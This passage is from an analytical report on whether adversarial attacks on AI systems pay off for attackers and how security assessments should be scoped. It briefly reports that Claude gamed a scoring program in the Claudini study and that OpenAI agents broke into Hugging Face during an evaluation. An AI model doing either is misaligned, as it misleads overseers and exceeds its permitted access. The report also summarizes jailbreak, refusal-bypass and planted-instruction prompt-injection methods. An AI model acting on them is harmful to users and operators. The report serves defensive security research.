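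Unlike a criminal, a litigant can run the test openly and pay experts to do it, and may need only one convincing result. Litigants have nothing to launder and little to lose from being identified. They also have an easier way to get evidence, because a court can order the company to hand over its records. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* notes that the 2025 American ruling on Anthropic's use of books relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. Lawsuits therefore show that extraction has a practical use, but they are poor evidence that criminals will adopt it.

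### What the defences cost

Removing repeated text from the training data, known as deduplication, is an obvious first step. Earlier studies cited in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* found that duplication significantly increases word-for-word leakage. Deduplication mainly requires computing power to find the copies. But a program that removes duplicate documents will keep 200 different letters that all contain the same patient's address.

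Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning takes less computing and, in tests by Ilić and colleagues, greatly reduced leakage. A company would still have to check that the resulting model performed as well as a fully fine-tuned one.

Furukawa and Oprea measured the effect of removing personal details from data before training. The models' general quality fell only slightly, but they became worse at tasks that legitimately involve personal details, such as editing a patient's email to a doctor, because they had learned to write placeholders like "PERSON" where a name belonged. The share of usable responses on these tasks fell from 100 percent to 64.3 percent for the medical model and 84.8 percent for the legal one. The removal software also missed nearly half the mentions of locations.

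Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the chance of ending up with any particular model. A number, ε, sets how much "barely" allows, and in the strict version it also limits membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

If ε is 1, an attack with a 1 percent false-positive rate can detect at most about 2.7 percent of members. If ε is 5, the calculated limit is 148 percent, which doesn't restrict the attack. Developers achieve differential privacy by capping each record's influence on training and adding random noise, which also makes it harder for the model to learn. According to Furukawa and Oprea, earlier work found a substantial loss of quality at the settings needed to protect personal details. A model described as differentially private can also still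 leak data, since the attack in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* recovered the social security number it targeted even after this kind of training.

Refusals and output filters don't require retraining, and they make attacks harder. Getting GPT-4.1 to continue the Harry Potter book took about 20 times as many attempts as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. But Ahmed and colleagues avoided Claude's later refusals by asking for shorter replies, and GPT-4.1 sometimes complied with a request it had refused earlier. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning, while fine-tuned models reproduced runs of over 460 words, so the text was already in the parameters. Once a company publishes those parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter.

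## Cheaper compute and automated attack tools

Many attacks on AI models take a lot of computing, expertise, or both. Both are getting cheaper, but they affect different terms in the attacker's return. Cheaper computing mostly lowers c, the cost per target, because an attacker pays for computing each time they tune an input to a new target. Tools that replace expert labour lower F, the fixed cost, because the attacker pays for expertise once, when they develop the attack.

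The division isn't perfect. Hofer and colleagues needed about 22 hours of processor time to make one injection string meant for many tasks, and that time counts towards F because the attacker can reuse the string. But the difference affects who attacks, because a lower F makes attacks possible for people who don't already know how to carry them out, while a lower c helps those who do.

### Agents that break published defences

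In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do the work of a researcher who breaks defences against doctored images. They collected 75 defences. Of these, 51 were real research code, which they found by searching more than 600,000 papers, and 24 came from a Google self-study course that had simplified the code for students. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images slightly so that the defended model misread them. The agent succeeded if the model's accuracy fell to less than half its normal level.

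Of the agents tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most real-world defences, 11 of 51 (21 percent), but only 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the exercises, breaking 18 (75 percent).

Most failures came before the attack had really started. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real-world defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22 of them. Untidy code was a large part of the problem. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of one programming library.

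Model fees ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. At the top price, an agent that broke 21 percent of defences would cost about $18 per success, less than most specialists charge for an hour.

Scores soon rose. The conference version of the paper, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the real-world defences and 79 percent of the exercises, while the best combination of agents broke 37 and 87 percent. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current agents can probably break more.

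The benchmark is a weaker guide to attacks on products because the agents had each defence's full code, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Researchers had also already published attacks on some of the defences, although showing an agent the published attack didn't help it much.

### Agents that improve the attacks

A year later, agents were improving attack algorithms as well as applying them. In *Claudini* (March 2026, later revised), researchers gave agents 33 published algorithms for computing attack strings against language models, the algorithms' past results, and a program that scored new versions within a fixed amount of compute. An agent would read the results, write a new version, test it and check the score, repeating this about 100 times per run.

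The researchers first tried this on an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe, so that a chatbot's owner can block the unsafe ones. The best published algorithm got the model to label 47.5 percent of 40 harmful requests as safe. In two separate runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that succeeded 75 and 80 percent of the time.

For a second test, the agents developed algorithms to make three unrelated models write random tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms on a version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82 percent for the best published method after automatic tuning.

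The agents made good algorithms easier to develop, and these algorithms worked on the new model too. But the attacker still needed white-box access to that model's parameters to compute each string. An attack in this test also only had to make the model write one particular word, which is easier than getting an agent to make a payment.

The agents relied heavily on the library of published algorithms. The researchers scored each algorithm by its loss, which is lower for a better attack. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library but 2.12 when it started from a single older algorithm, even though it could search the internet. Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing algorithms and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to continue a search that had stopped improving.

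People also had to watch for false progress. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began exploiting the scoring, for example by trying many random starting points on the same practice request. This improved the score but not the attack's performance on new requests.

The researchers see limited potential for serious misuse because the attacks need gradients and are not dramatically stronger than earlier ones. That is reasonable for closed models but less reassuring for a company that runs an open one. The researchers published their code and the attacks the agents found, so an attacker doesn't have to assemble a library of attacks. The attacker doesn't need Claude either, since Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, found algorithms about as good.

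Later projects can build on these algorithms. In *Heads of Security* (2026), researchers used the same process to attack their own defence. GPT-5.6 Sol worked through 50 versions with full access to the defended model, and the successful line of versions began with an algorithm Kimi had found in the earlier project.

Cheaper development doesn't help an attacker much if the attack is still weak. In *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)*, Tran, Kotevska and Xiong (2026) had agents design up to 100 new tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. The tests used only the model's generated text. The best designs beat the leading human-designed method on overall accuracy in all six comparisons. But at a 1 percent false-positive rate, they detected only 8 to 13 percent of the texts that were in the training data, which is little use to a blackmailer when such texts are rare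 among the candidates.

### What one attack costs

The *Claudini* researchers allowed 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations for each attack on the OpenAI model. Suppose that one modern accelerator, the kind of processor that data centres use for AI, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on this work. The attack then takes

(3 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 750 seconds

or 12.5 minutes. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour, that costs about 63 cents. Because some attacks fail, each success costs about 78 cents with the agents' best algorithm and $1.32 with the best published one.

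The actual cost could be several times higher. At a quarter of the assumed speed, one attack would take 50 minutes and cost $2.50. Each attack on the larger model trained to resist injection had a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, which would cost about $2.08 at the assumed speed.

These costs are already so low that cheaper computing would change few attackers' decisions. Halving the rental price would save 31 cents per attack. That saving hardly matters if a success earns $300, and although it is large compared with the 10 cents a success might earn in advertising, the attack would still lose money. Computing is a bigger obstacle when the attacker has to train whole models, as in the strongest membership inference attacks.

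Developing an algorithm can be cheap too. In the search on unrelated models, Claude tried 100 algorithms on five practice tasks each. If every trial used its full allowance of 10¹⁷ operations, the search took about 35 hours on one accelerator and cost $104 at the same rental price, plus the fees for Claude.

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) measures the cost of a different kind of attack, in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrote a program that generates prompts to get past chatbots' refusals. The full run cost $116, took about 15.4 hours and required no rented accelerators.

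Neither figure includes the cost of the earlier research that supplied the starting methods, or the wages of the people who set up the experiments. But academics have already paid for and published the earlier research, so an attacker gets that part of F for free.

In the worked case, the research attack would still have done far worse than the crude one even if it had cost nothing to develop. Lower development costs matter more for attacks that can only reach a few targets.

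### Smaller groups of victims

If L is zero, an attacker breaks even when the number of targets is

n = F ÷ (pV − c)

In the worked example, an average target is worth $350. The criminal needs 143 targets to make a profit if the attack costs $50,000 to develop, but only two if it costs $500. At the lower cost, an attack on software that only a dozen companies use could be worth developing.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued that language models would change ordinary cybercrime. Criminals have had to choose between studying a few rich targets closely and attacking huge numbers of people in the same way. Ransomware, for example, locks every victim's files because nearly everybody wants their files back. Many victims might pay more to keep a particular email private, but finding that email used to take a person hours of reading.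 Software with a few thousand users may also contain easy flaws that nobody has looked for, because attacking so few people would not have repaid the work.

A language model can do the reading that attackers would otherwise do themselves. This weakens Herley's argument that an attack can't scale if any step requires human effort for each target. The attacks can also stay profitable when the model makes mistakes. If one attempted attack in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the criminal loses about a tenth of the income.

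Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on public data, their own accounts and other controlled set-ups.

| Task | Result | Cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron | More than 600 found, compared with just over 300 by a conventional tool | $60–100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool |
| Find material for blackmail in the same emails | One employee's affair identified | Several thousand dollars |
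| Find flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each | 19 confirmed flaws, three of them serious | $270 |
| Operate a bank's website to transfer money | All the steps completed in a simulated attack | $3 |

They acknowledge that some of these attacks weren't yet profitable. Finding three serious flaws cost only $270, but each extension had few users to rob, and people had to check 54 reports to confirm the 19 real flaws. The bank would also have blocked a real version of the last attack by asking the customer to confirm a transfer to a new recipient. The password search would be profitable if each extra password were worth more than 40 cents and checking the results cost nothing.

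Their argument is based on falling prices. GPT-4o mini, which did the password search, was better at the task than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

Agents' abilities have since improved a great deal. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues thought language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. By October 2026 Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues were using agents to find flaws in Windows drivers, the Linux and Apple kernels, device firmware and web applications. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* reports that the same general approach worked on all of them.

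Better abilities don't prove that criminals are making money from small groups. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled people has protected small targets, and that agents which rarely succeed can still be profitable because each attempt costs so little. Their argument is about incentives and leaves out some costs. Thousands of failed attempts give defenders plenty to detect, which lowers p and may raise L. A criminal who finds 1,000 embarrassing emails must also send 1,000 threats and collect the payments without getting caught.

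The argument applies to AI systems with the further restriction that automation reduces the work an attack takes but doesn't give the attacker more access to the system. Consider a small insurer that has trained its own model to spot false claims. Few people would spend weeks learning to fool a model that only one company uses, but an agent might do the work for a few dollars. It would still need the model's parameters, a good surrogate model, or enough chances to submit claims and see the decisions.

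### Ordinary hacking gets cheaper too

An attacker can use a capable agent to look for unpatched software or a stolen password that still works, so automation also makes these alternatives to attacking an AI model more rewarding.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures this ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, followed by GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. CyberScoop reports that in later tests, a newer version of Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The simulated networks are small and have no defenders, so real companies should be harder to break into.

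Agents have also become better at turning known flaws into working attacks. Anthropic tested its models on a benchmark, built by Carnegie Mellon researchers, of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. All the models could reach or trigger the flaws, but only those from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards got any further towards a working attack. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* says Mythos did much better than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark but was very expensive to run. A criminal could recover a high development cost by using the finished attack on everyone who hasn't updated their browser.

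Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that people who think the claims about Mythos are exaggerated point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos is unique, but a second capable model makes conventional hacking easier.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, they too took a conventional route.

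Plain-language attacks on AI agents are also becoming automated. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, had AI agents attack two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, running models from MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The attacking agents couldn't see inside the models. They proposed explanations for why an attack should work, tested them, and kept those that repeatedly held up. On new tasks, with one attempt each, the resulting attacks succeeded 47.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 32.8 percent for the best existing search method.

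That average includes tests in which the attacker was the assistant's own user. In one set of tests where the attacker could only plant text in material the assistant would read, such as a web page, the success rate was 20 to 25 percent, still at least about twice that of the best alternative. An attacker who can get such results without gradients has less reason to compute attack strings.

Suppose agents cut the development cost of both attacks in the worked case by 90 percent, to $5,000 for the research attack and $100 for the crude one. The research attack then earns $30,000 and the crude one $98,900. If agents also double the crude attack's success rate to 10 percent, it earns $198,900. The research attack falls further behind even though it has become much cheaper.

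Automation arguably helps unfamiliar attacks more than familiar ones. In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues point out that criminals can already get ready-made tools for many common flaws, so a language model adds little there. Attacks on AI models have fewer such tools and need rarer skills, so automation can remove more of F. An agent can also practise on a downloaded model and learn within minutes whether an attack works. But criminals can also practise on a downloaded browser, and a popular browser has more users than most AI products.

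Defenders can still reverse the ranking, as in the original worked case, by making the simple attack fail. Mao and colleagues, for example, cut the success rate of their attacks in one set of tests by 41 percentage points by removing the conditions the attacks depended on.

Simple prompt injection is already failing against some models. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested standard injection phrases and hand-written attacks on GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no attack succeeded more than 5.6 percent of the time. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers allowed 15 attempts had success rates of 2.0 percent against Claude Opus 5, 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Luna.

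This doesn't yet push many attackers towards gradient-based attacks. A criminal who can't fool Claude Opus 5 can look for people who use a weaker model. Strings computed on a small open model also transferred poorly to closed models, so an attacker who gives up on simple phrases would probably try automated plain-language attacks first. The pressure to use gradients should be greater where a company runs an open model that resists ordinary injection.

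### How to recognise a shift

Automation may increase every kind of attack on AI models, so a rise in recorded attacks wouldn't be enough to show that adversarial methods are gaining on other methods. The share of successful attacks that use adversarial methods would be more informative, especially among attackers with the same goal. To measure that share, investigators would need to find out how the attacker made each input, for example from code recovered from the attacker's computer.

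Criminal markets could provide earlier evidence, since most mass attackers buy or rent their tools. If a service sold computed attacks on a popular model and kept its customers, that would suggest the method is profitable. A single advertisement would be weak evidence, because the seller might be cheating the buyers.

Researchers could compare the methods directly by giving each the same budget and goal against the same product. Hofer and colleagues compared computed inputs with plain language, as did Han and colleagues, and the two experiments had opposite results. Neither experiment included a conventional break-in, which may be cheaper than either method.

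A further test would let agents choose their own method. Researchers could build a simulated company with ordinary software flaws and an AI system that approves payments, then ask an agent to steal money and record what it tries and how much each attempt costs. They could repeat the test as they fix the ordinary flaws one by one. If the agent turned to computed adversarial attacks only after most of the flaws were fixed, conventional hacking would still be the easier way to attack companies with average security. If it chose them while the ordinary flaws were still there, they would have become competitive with conventional hacking.

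## Whether product assessments have a blind spot

A company about to release an AI product has to decide what its security testers should try before it knows which attack methods will become competitive. Assessments have a time limit, so testers sensibly start with the attacks that criminals already use. But if every assessment leaves out research-only attacks, companies may not notice when one becomes practical.

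### What guidance tells testers to cover

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a free guide from a non-profit software security foundation, divides testing into three parts. Conventional penetration testing looks for ordinary flaws, such as weak access controls. Validation checks whether the model still performs as intended, which can reveal tampering. AI security testing simulates attacks on the model and the system around it. The guide gives a short list of key threats for this third part.

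| Type of system | Key threats to test for |
|---|---|
| Predictive, such as a fraud detector | Evasion, theft of the model, poisoning |
| Generative, such as a chatbot | Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive data, unsafe handling of the model's output |
| Agent | Hijacked goals, unauthorised use of tools, poisoned memory, attacks that spread between agents, escape, abuse of delegated powers |

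The list for generative systems omits altered images and extraction, even though chatbots now read pictures and rivals most want to copy the leading language models. Testers are urged to consult the guide's full catalogue of threats, but a tester who worked only from this list would miss these attacks.

Two other references are broader but don't set the scope of a test. NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the American standards institute, covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems. For generative systems it covers supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. The MITRE ATLAS catalogue contained 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, far more than anyone could try in a short assessment.

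There is less evidence about what testers do. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that testers concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the system, its users and the decisions behind its design. They also want more attention to real-world attacks, which are often simpler than those in academic papers. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the first ready-made scenarios for practising attacks from the catalogue included prompt injection against company chatbots. None of these sources gives the number of commercial assessments that try altered images, extraction or membership inference, or the cost of such tests, so the size of any gap is unknown.

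### What an evasion test involves

OWASP AI Exchange's instructions for testing evasion are thorough. The tester first determines which inputs an attacker could realistically submit. Someone who can only stand in front of a low-resolution camera, for example, can't control individual pixels. If an attacker could get the model's parameters, the tester uses gradients. Otherwise, the tester tries queries alone, then attacks built on a surrogate model, then common-sense changes such as typing errors. The tester stops after finding a harmful input or spending as much effort as a likely attacker would.

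The guide gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester assumes that nobody can steal the model, and a search using only queries finds nothing harmful. But a database of horse pictures with ages is available, and the likely attacker is a machine learning expert with several days to spare. The tester trains a surrogate model, uses it to compute altered pictures, and finds one that would cause unacceptable harm on the real product, so the product fails the test.

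Such a test can take up much of an assessment. At an illustrative rate of $2,000 a day, five days on a surrogate would cost $10,000. Free tools help, but the guide's reviews show that they cover different attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox supports tests for evasion, copying and membership inference but not prompt injection. The guide also warns that these tools rely on published attacks, so a product that passes may still be vulnerable to a new one.

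### The argument for a blind spot

The argument consists of five claims, and different people hold them:

- Testers can't find a weakness they never test for, so a clean report proves little about untested attacks. OWASP AI Exchange agrees, and tells testers that "coverage gaps are findings".
- Companies' monitoring may not notice the attacks. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, point out that a defender often can't tell an attack from an unusual but genuine input.
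- A weakness in a trained model can take longer to fix than a flaw in code. Evtimov and colleagues hold this view too, after examining products with millions of users.
- Too few people have the skills to run these tests. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, say that security and machine learning professionals lack the tools and knowledge for comprehensive penetration tests of AI. A stronger version of the claim is that testers who never practise will lose the skills they have.
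- The conditions that make an attack worthwhile can change faster than companies revise their tests. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, partly accept this, although their main argument is on the other side.

None of these works combines all five claims. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "blind spot", but applies it to researchers who ignore ordinary security measures.

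### The case for managing the risk by design

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't need robust models, which attackers can't easily fool. Training these models can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and they are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues compare that loss of accuracy with the harm that attacks would do.

Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, attackers send a share a of its inputs, and every attack succeeds. A robust model makes mistakes on attackers' inputs only as often as on any others, but its accuracy is lower by z. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the two models do equally well when

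z = kaA / (1 − a + ka)

Raff and colleagues consider the case where k is 1, which reduces the formula to z = aA. If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using. It can therefore lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, even before counting the cost of training.

The answer changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack costs ten times as much, the company can accept a loss of 8.7 points. If it costs 100 times as much, the company can accept almost 48 points, or about 0.9 if only one input in 10,000 is an attack. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. The formula therefore supports their conclusion only for companies that face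 few attacks or can absorb the losses.

Their better argument is that a company can often make an attack unprofitable without changing the model. They recommend several measures:

- Require a credit card or another form of registration before anyone can query the model.
- Sign each training example and its label cryptographically, so that later tampering becomes obvious.
- Keep a trusted copy of the training data offline.
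- Retrain the model regularly, so that attacks built on the old version may stop working.
- Check a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which also gives a rough upper limit on how common attacks are.

In 2025 Raff and colleagues published a version of the paper with eight case studies at a conference on AI, ethics and society. One is the $77 million face-check fraud against China's tax system. The tax office could have made the fraud much harder by registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys. But for the antivirus product Cylance, robust methods were among the few workable defences, because anyone could install the product at home, take it apart and learn which pieces of text would make malware look harmless.

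Evtimov and colleagues also recommend looking at the whole system. They had full access to the products they examined and found that many flaws came from the code that combined several models' outputs. Making each model more accurate wouldn't have fixed those flaws. Attackers seldom succeeded on their first try, even when they knew every component, so a product that stops answering after several suspicious inputs could block many attacks. The researchers considered unsophisticated attacks more likely than computed ones, and just as hard to stop.

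Eykholt and colleagues add that reviewers judge attacks more leniently than defences. They criticise a 2023 paper in which a hospital employee evades a model that detects improper access to patient records. The attacker has the model's parameters and knows at least 30 percent of a week's access requests, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know about 140 of them. Someone in the IT department could supply the rest, but that person could probably bypass the model altogether.

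### What an extra test displaces

Testers who spend a day on a computed attack can't use that day to look for flaws that criminals use now. The value of a day of testing is roughly the chance of finding a flaw, times the chance that an attacker would have used it, times the resulting loss.

Suppose a day of ordinary testing has a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw, attackers would use one such flaw in ten, and the loss would be $100,000. The day is worth $3,000. A day spent on altered images might find a weakness half the time, but if the chance that anyone would exploit it is 0.2 percent, the day is worth only $100. The chance of exploitation would have to be 6 percent for the two days to be worth the same. These invented figures show why a high success rate in the laboratory isn't enough reason to include an attack in an assessment.

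The comparison also depends on how much testing the company has already done. By the tenth day, testers may have found nearly all the ordinary flaws they will find. If another day of ordinary testing had only a 0.5 percent chance of finding one, it would be worth $50, and the day on altered images would be the better choice. The objection about displaced tests is strongest for companies that have done little security work.

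### How the claims stand up

Untested attacks produce no findings, and summaries of many assessments can hide the lack of testing. Suppose a security firm tests 200 products, tries altered images on ten of them, and succeeds on five. Reporting that the firm found this weakness in 2.5 percent of products would be accurate but misleading, because half of the products it tested for the weakness were vulnerable.

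A test that finds nothing may have missed a weakness. If an attack works 3 percent of the time, 100 attempts will all fail about one time in 20. OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks testers to report success rates instead of a pass or fail. Besides assessments, companies can give some weight to studies of real attacks, such as Apruzzese and colleagues' study of phishing logs.

Whether the claim about monitoring holds depends on where the attacker prepares. Eykholt and colleagues ran attacks on small image classifiers, 100 times for each combination of attack and model. Without monitoring, every attack eventually succeeded. They then added Blacklight, a detector that looks for a series of very similar queries. Against an ordinary model, the success rate fell to 41 percent for a gradient attack and 24 percent for one that used only queries. Against a model hardened by training on attacks, the rates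 were 7 and 13 percent.

An attacker could hide by sending harmless images between the suspicious ones. Adding 35 rounds of harmless images raised the success rates against the hardened model to 25 and 23 percent, and attackers who sent enough to outlast the detector's memory nearly always succeeded. This takes more queries, and an attacker who misjudges the length of that memory may get caught. The experiment involved only one user at a time, but a real attacker could spread queries across many accounts.

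Companies can build monitoring that detects repeated probing, but it doesn't help when the attacker prepares an altered photo on a downloaded model and sends only the finished version. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a product needs a robust model if the attacker already has a working input. For products built on open models, the claim about monitoring may go much further than their experiment supports.

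Evtimov and colleagues also give good reasons to think that trained models are slow to fix. Other software may depend on a model's outputs having a particular pattern, so a company may have to run the old version alongside the new one until it has enough new data. Weaknesses in models can therefore "persist for long periods of time". They suggest leaving the model alone and putting defences around it, since engineers can update those quickly, just as they can change a payment cap quickly.

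These remedies work only while the company controls the product. Nobody can recall a model that strangers have downloaded. A company should therefore test for privacy attacks before it releases a model's parameters, even if it has no evidence that criminals use such attacks.

The claim about skills has the weakest support. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students but no academic researchers. Among the professionals, those with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on AI. A machine learning background had no significant link to this worry, but 12 people are too few to rule one out. Among the students, nine had learned about attacks on websites from hacking contests, and only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way. This suggests the skills are scarce, but it can't show that people are losing them. The statement that professionals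 lack the necessary tools and knowledge comes from the paper's background discussion, not the survey.

Automation may also make up for some of the shortage. Testers can use the same agents as attackers, and *Claudini* proposes automated attack search as a minimum standard for evaluating defences. Someone still has to decide which attacks matter and check whether a successful attack would cause harm. A company could keep the skill to do this by having a few people practise regularly, without adding a specialist test to every assessment.

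The most persuasive claim is that conditions can change quickly, and Raff and colleagues' work helps show why. They doubted that anyone would copy a model when it might be easier to build one, but developers have since reported distillation campaigns with millions of exchanges. Their case study on machine translation assumes that a thief must copy more than 100 languages, which would take over 5,000 separate attacks, one for each language pair, but a company that sells translation between English and Japanese needs only one pair.

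They also judge attacks that rely on full knowledge of the model to be impractical against the average company, because the attacker would usually have to break into its computers first. That is no longer a safe assumption, since a company may now use an open model that anyone can download. Their advice still suits many organisations, but each has to check whether the assumptions hold for its own product.

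Raff and colleagues warn that if companies improve only their ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest route for attackers. They already treat governments, banks and successful suppliers of models to other companies as exceptions. They recommend that these organisations list the plausible attacks on each model and the circumstances in which someone might use them. For most other companies, a short review of the same kind would be a better response to the blind spot than a full set of specialist tests.

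### Choosing what to test

The review can take an hour or two per product if the people who built it are present. They should answer six questions for each family of attack:

1. What would a success be worth, and to whom?
2. Can the attacker query the model, download it or download a close relative?
3. What can the system do without a person's approval?
4. Which training data, retrieved documents or memories can outsiders change?
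5. Which sensitive records did the model learn from?
6. Is there an easier way to achieve the same goal?

The answers need checking against the actual system, as the gaps in Grosse and colleagues' survey suggest.

The next step is to choose between a specialist test and a cheaper check.

| Attack | When to run a specialist test | Cheaper check in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copying would save a rival a lot of money, and customers can query in bulk | Confirm that query limits and alerts for linked accounts work |
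| Evasion | A wrong output is valuable, and the attacker has the model, a good surrogate or many queries | Try simple changes by hand |
| Poisoning | Outsiders can write to data the system uses, and could profit from changing its behaviour | Trace where the data came from and verify downloaded files |
| Privacy attacks | The model learned from sensitive records, and people who can't see those records can query or download it | Ask the model for details of invented patients or customers added to its training data |

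If an attacker has an easier route to the same goal, testers should usually deal with that first and then repeat the review. A weak password on a shop's accounts system, for example, doesn't help an outside seller who wants a customer's agent to choose a particular kettle. But a company shouldn't wait for every easier route to be closed if a mistake would be irreversible, as with a published model, or if a fix would take many months.

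The assessment report should then list what the testers left out and why. For example, if the report says "We did not test altered images because the product accepts only text," the next team will know to test them if the product begins accepting images. Without that note, the team would have to guess whether the product had passed such a test.

### Three products

The following three products are hypothetical. A chatbot answers customers' questions about a shop's deliveries and returns. An AI purchasing agent buys office supplies for 40 companies. A clinic uses an open model, which it has fine-tuned on patients' notes, to draft letters.

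| Question | Help chatbot | Purchasing agent | Clinic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a success | Low, unless the shop must honour a false promise | Extra sales for a dishonest seller | Patients' private details |
| Attacker's access | Anyone can send text, but the model is closed | Sellers supply text and photos, and can download the same open model | Only staff can use it, but the clinic plans to publish it |
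| Permissions | Answers questions | Orders up to $500 from approved sellers | Drafts letters that a doctor checks |
| Data that outsiders can change | A customer forum that it searches | Product listings, and the agent's memory of them | Forms that patients fill in online |
| Sensitive training records | None | None | Notes on 20,000 patients |
| Easier routes | Simple prompts still work | Filters stop most text instructions | Someone could break into the patient database |

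The chatbot needs a conventional assessment with plain-language attacks. Testers should try to make it promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer, and place false instructions in a forum post to see whether it repeats them. They should submit the post through the forum, as a stranger would, because pasting it straight into the prompt would skip any filters. They shouldn't spend a day on computed text while ordinary sentences succeed. They can also postpone testing for membership inference, because the shop trained nothing on private records. If the shop later decides to let the chatbot issue refunds, it should repeat the assessment before turning that feature on.

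The purchasing agent is worth testing with altered photos. Suppose its customers place 20,000 relevant orders a month and an altered photo diverts 2 percent of them to one seller, who makes $5 on each. The seller would earn $2,000 a month, compared with $50 if the agent served a single customer placing 500 orders. The large shared customer base makes the attack worthwhile, and the spending limit wouldn't prevent it.

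Testers should first test whether rewritten product descriptions work, then tune photos on the agent's own model and others from the same family. They should also check whether a seller can plant a lasting preference in the agent's memory. To test the $500 limit, they should send forged orders directly to the payment service. If the limit exists only in the model's instructions, the service will accept a $5,000 order.

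The clinic should test its model for leaks of patient data because it plans to publish the model. While the model stays on the same protected computers as the notes, a thief would do better to steal the notes, so testers should start with the database. Before publication, they should compare the fine-tuned model with the original open one to see how reliably they can identify patients whose notes were in the training data. They should set a very low false-positive rate for this test and also try to recover names, addresses and identity numbers from the model.

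If the model leaks, the clinic could try LoRA, remove personal details from the notes or decide not to publish. It should repeat the test after any change, because a smaller leak may still be too large for medical records. The clinic should also verify the downloaded model before fine-tuning it. It has less reason to pay for a poisoning test, since a patient who planted a backdoor through an online form could at most alter a draft that a doctor will read.

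### When to widen the scope

A company should repeat the review when the product changes and when there is new evidence about attackers. The product's developers can watch for some of the signs:

- The company switches from a closed model to an open one, or publishes its own model.
- An agent gains the power to pay, send messages, run code or change its own permissions.
- The system starts to learn from, search or remember material that outsiders can edit.
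- The company starts training on customer, patient or employee records.
- Simple attacks that used to work now fail, but a success would still be valuable.

The security team can look for others:

- Logs show bursts of nearly identical inputs or groups of accounts asking related questions.
- Researchers release code for an attack that works on the product's model or a close relative.
- Criminals start to sell or use computed attacks on similar products.

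No single sign means a company must test everything. A company that adds a payment feature should test it for evasion and prompt injection, but the new feature doesn't affect the risk of membership inference. A burst of similar queries may come from a customer's badly written software, so the team should investigate before paying for a specialist.

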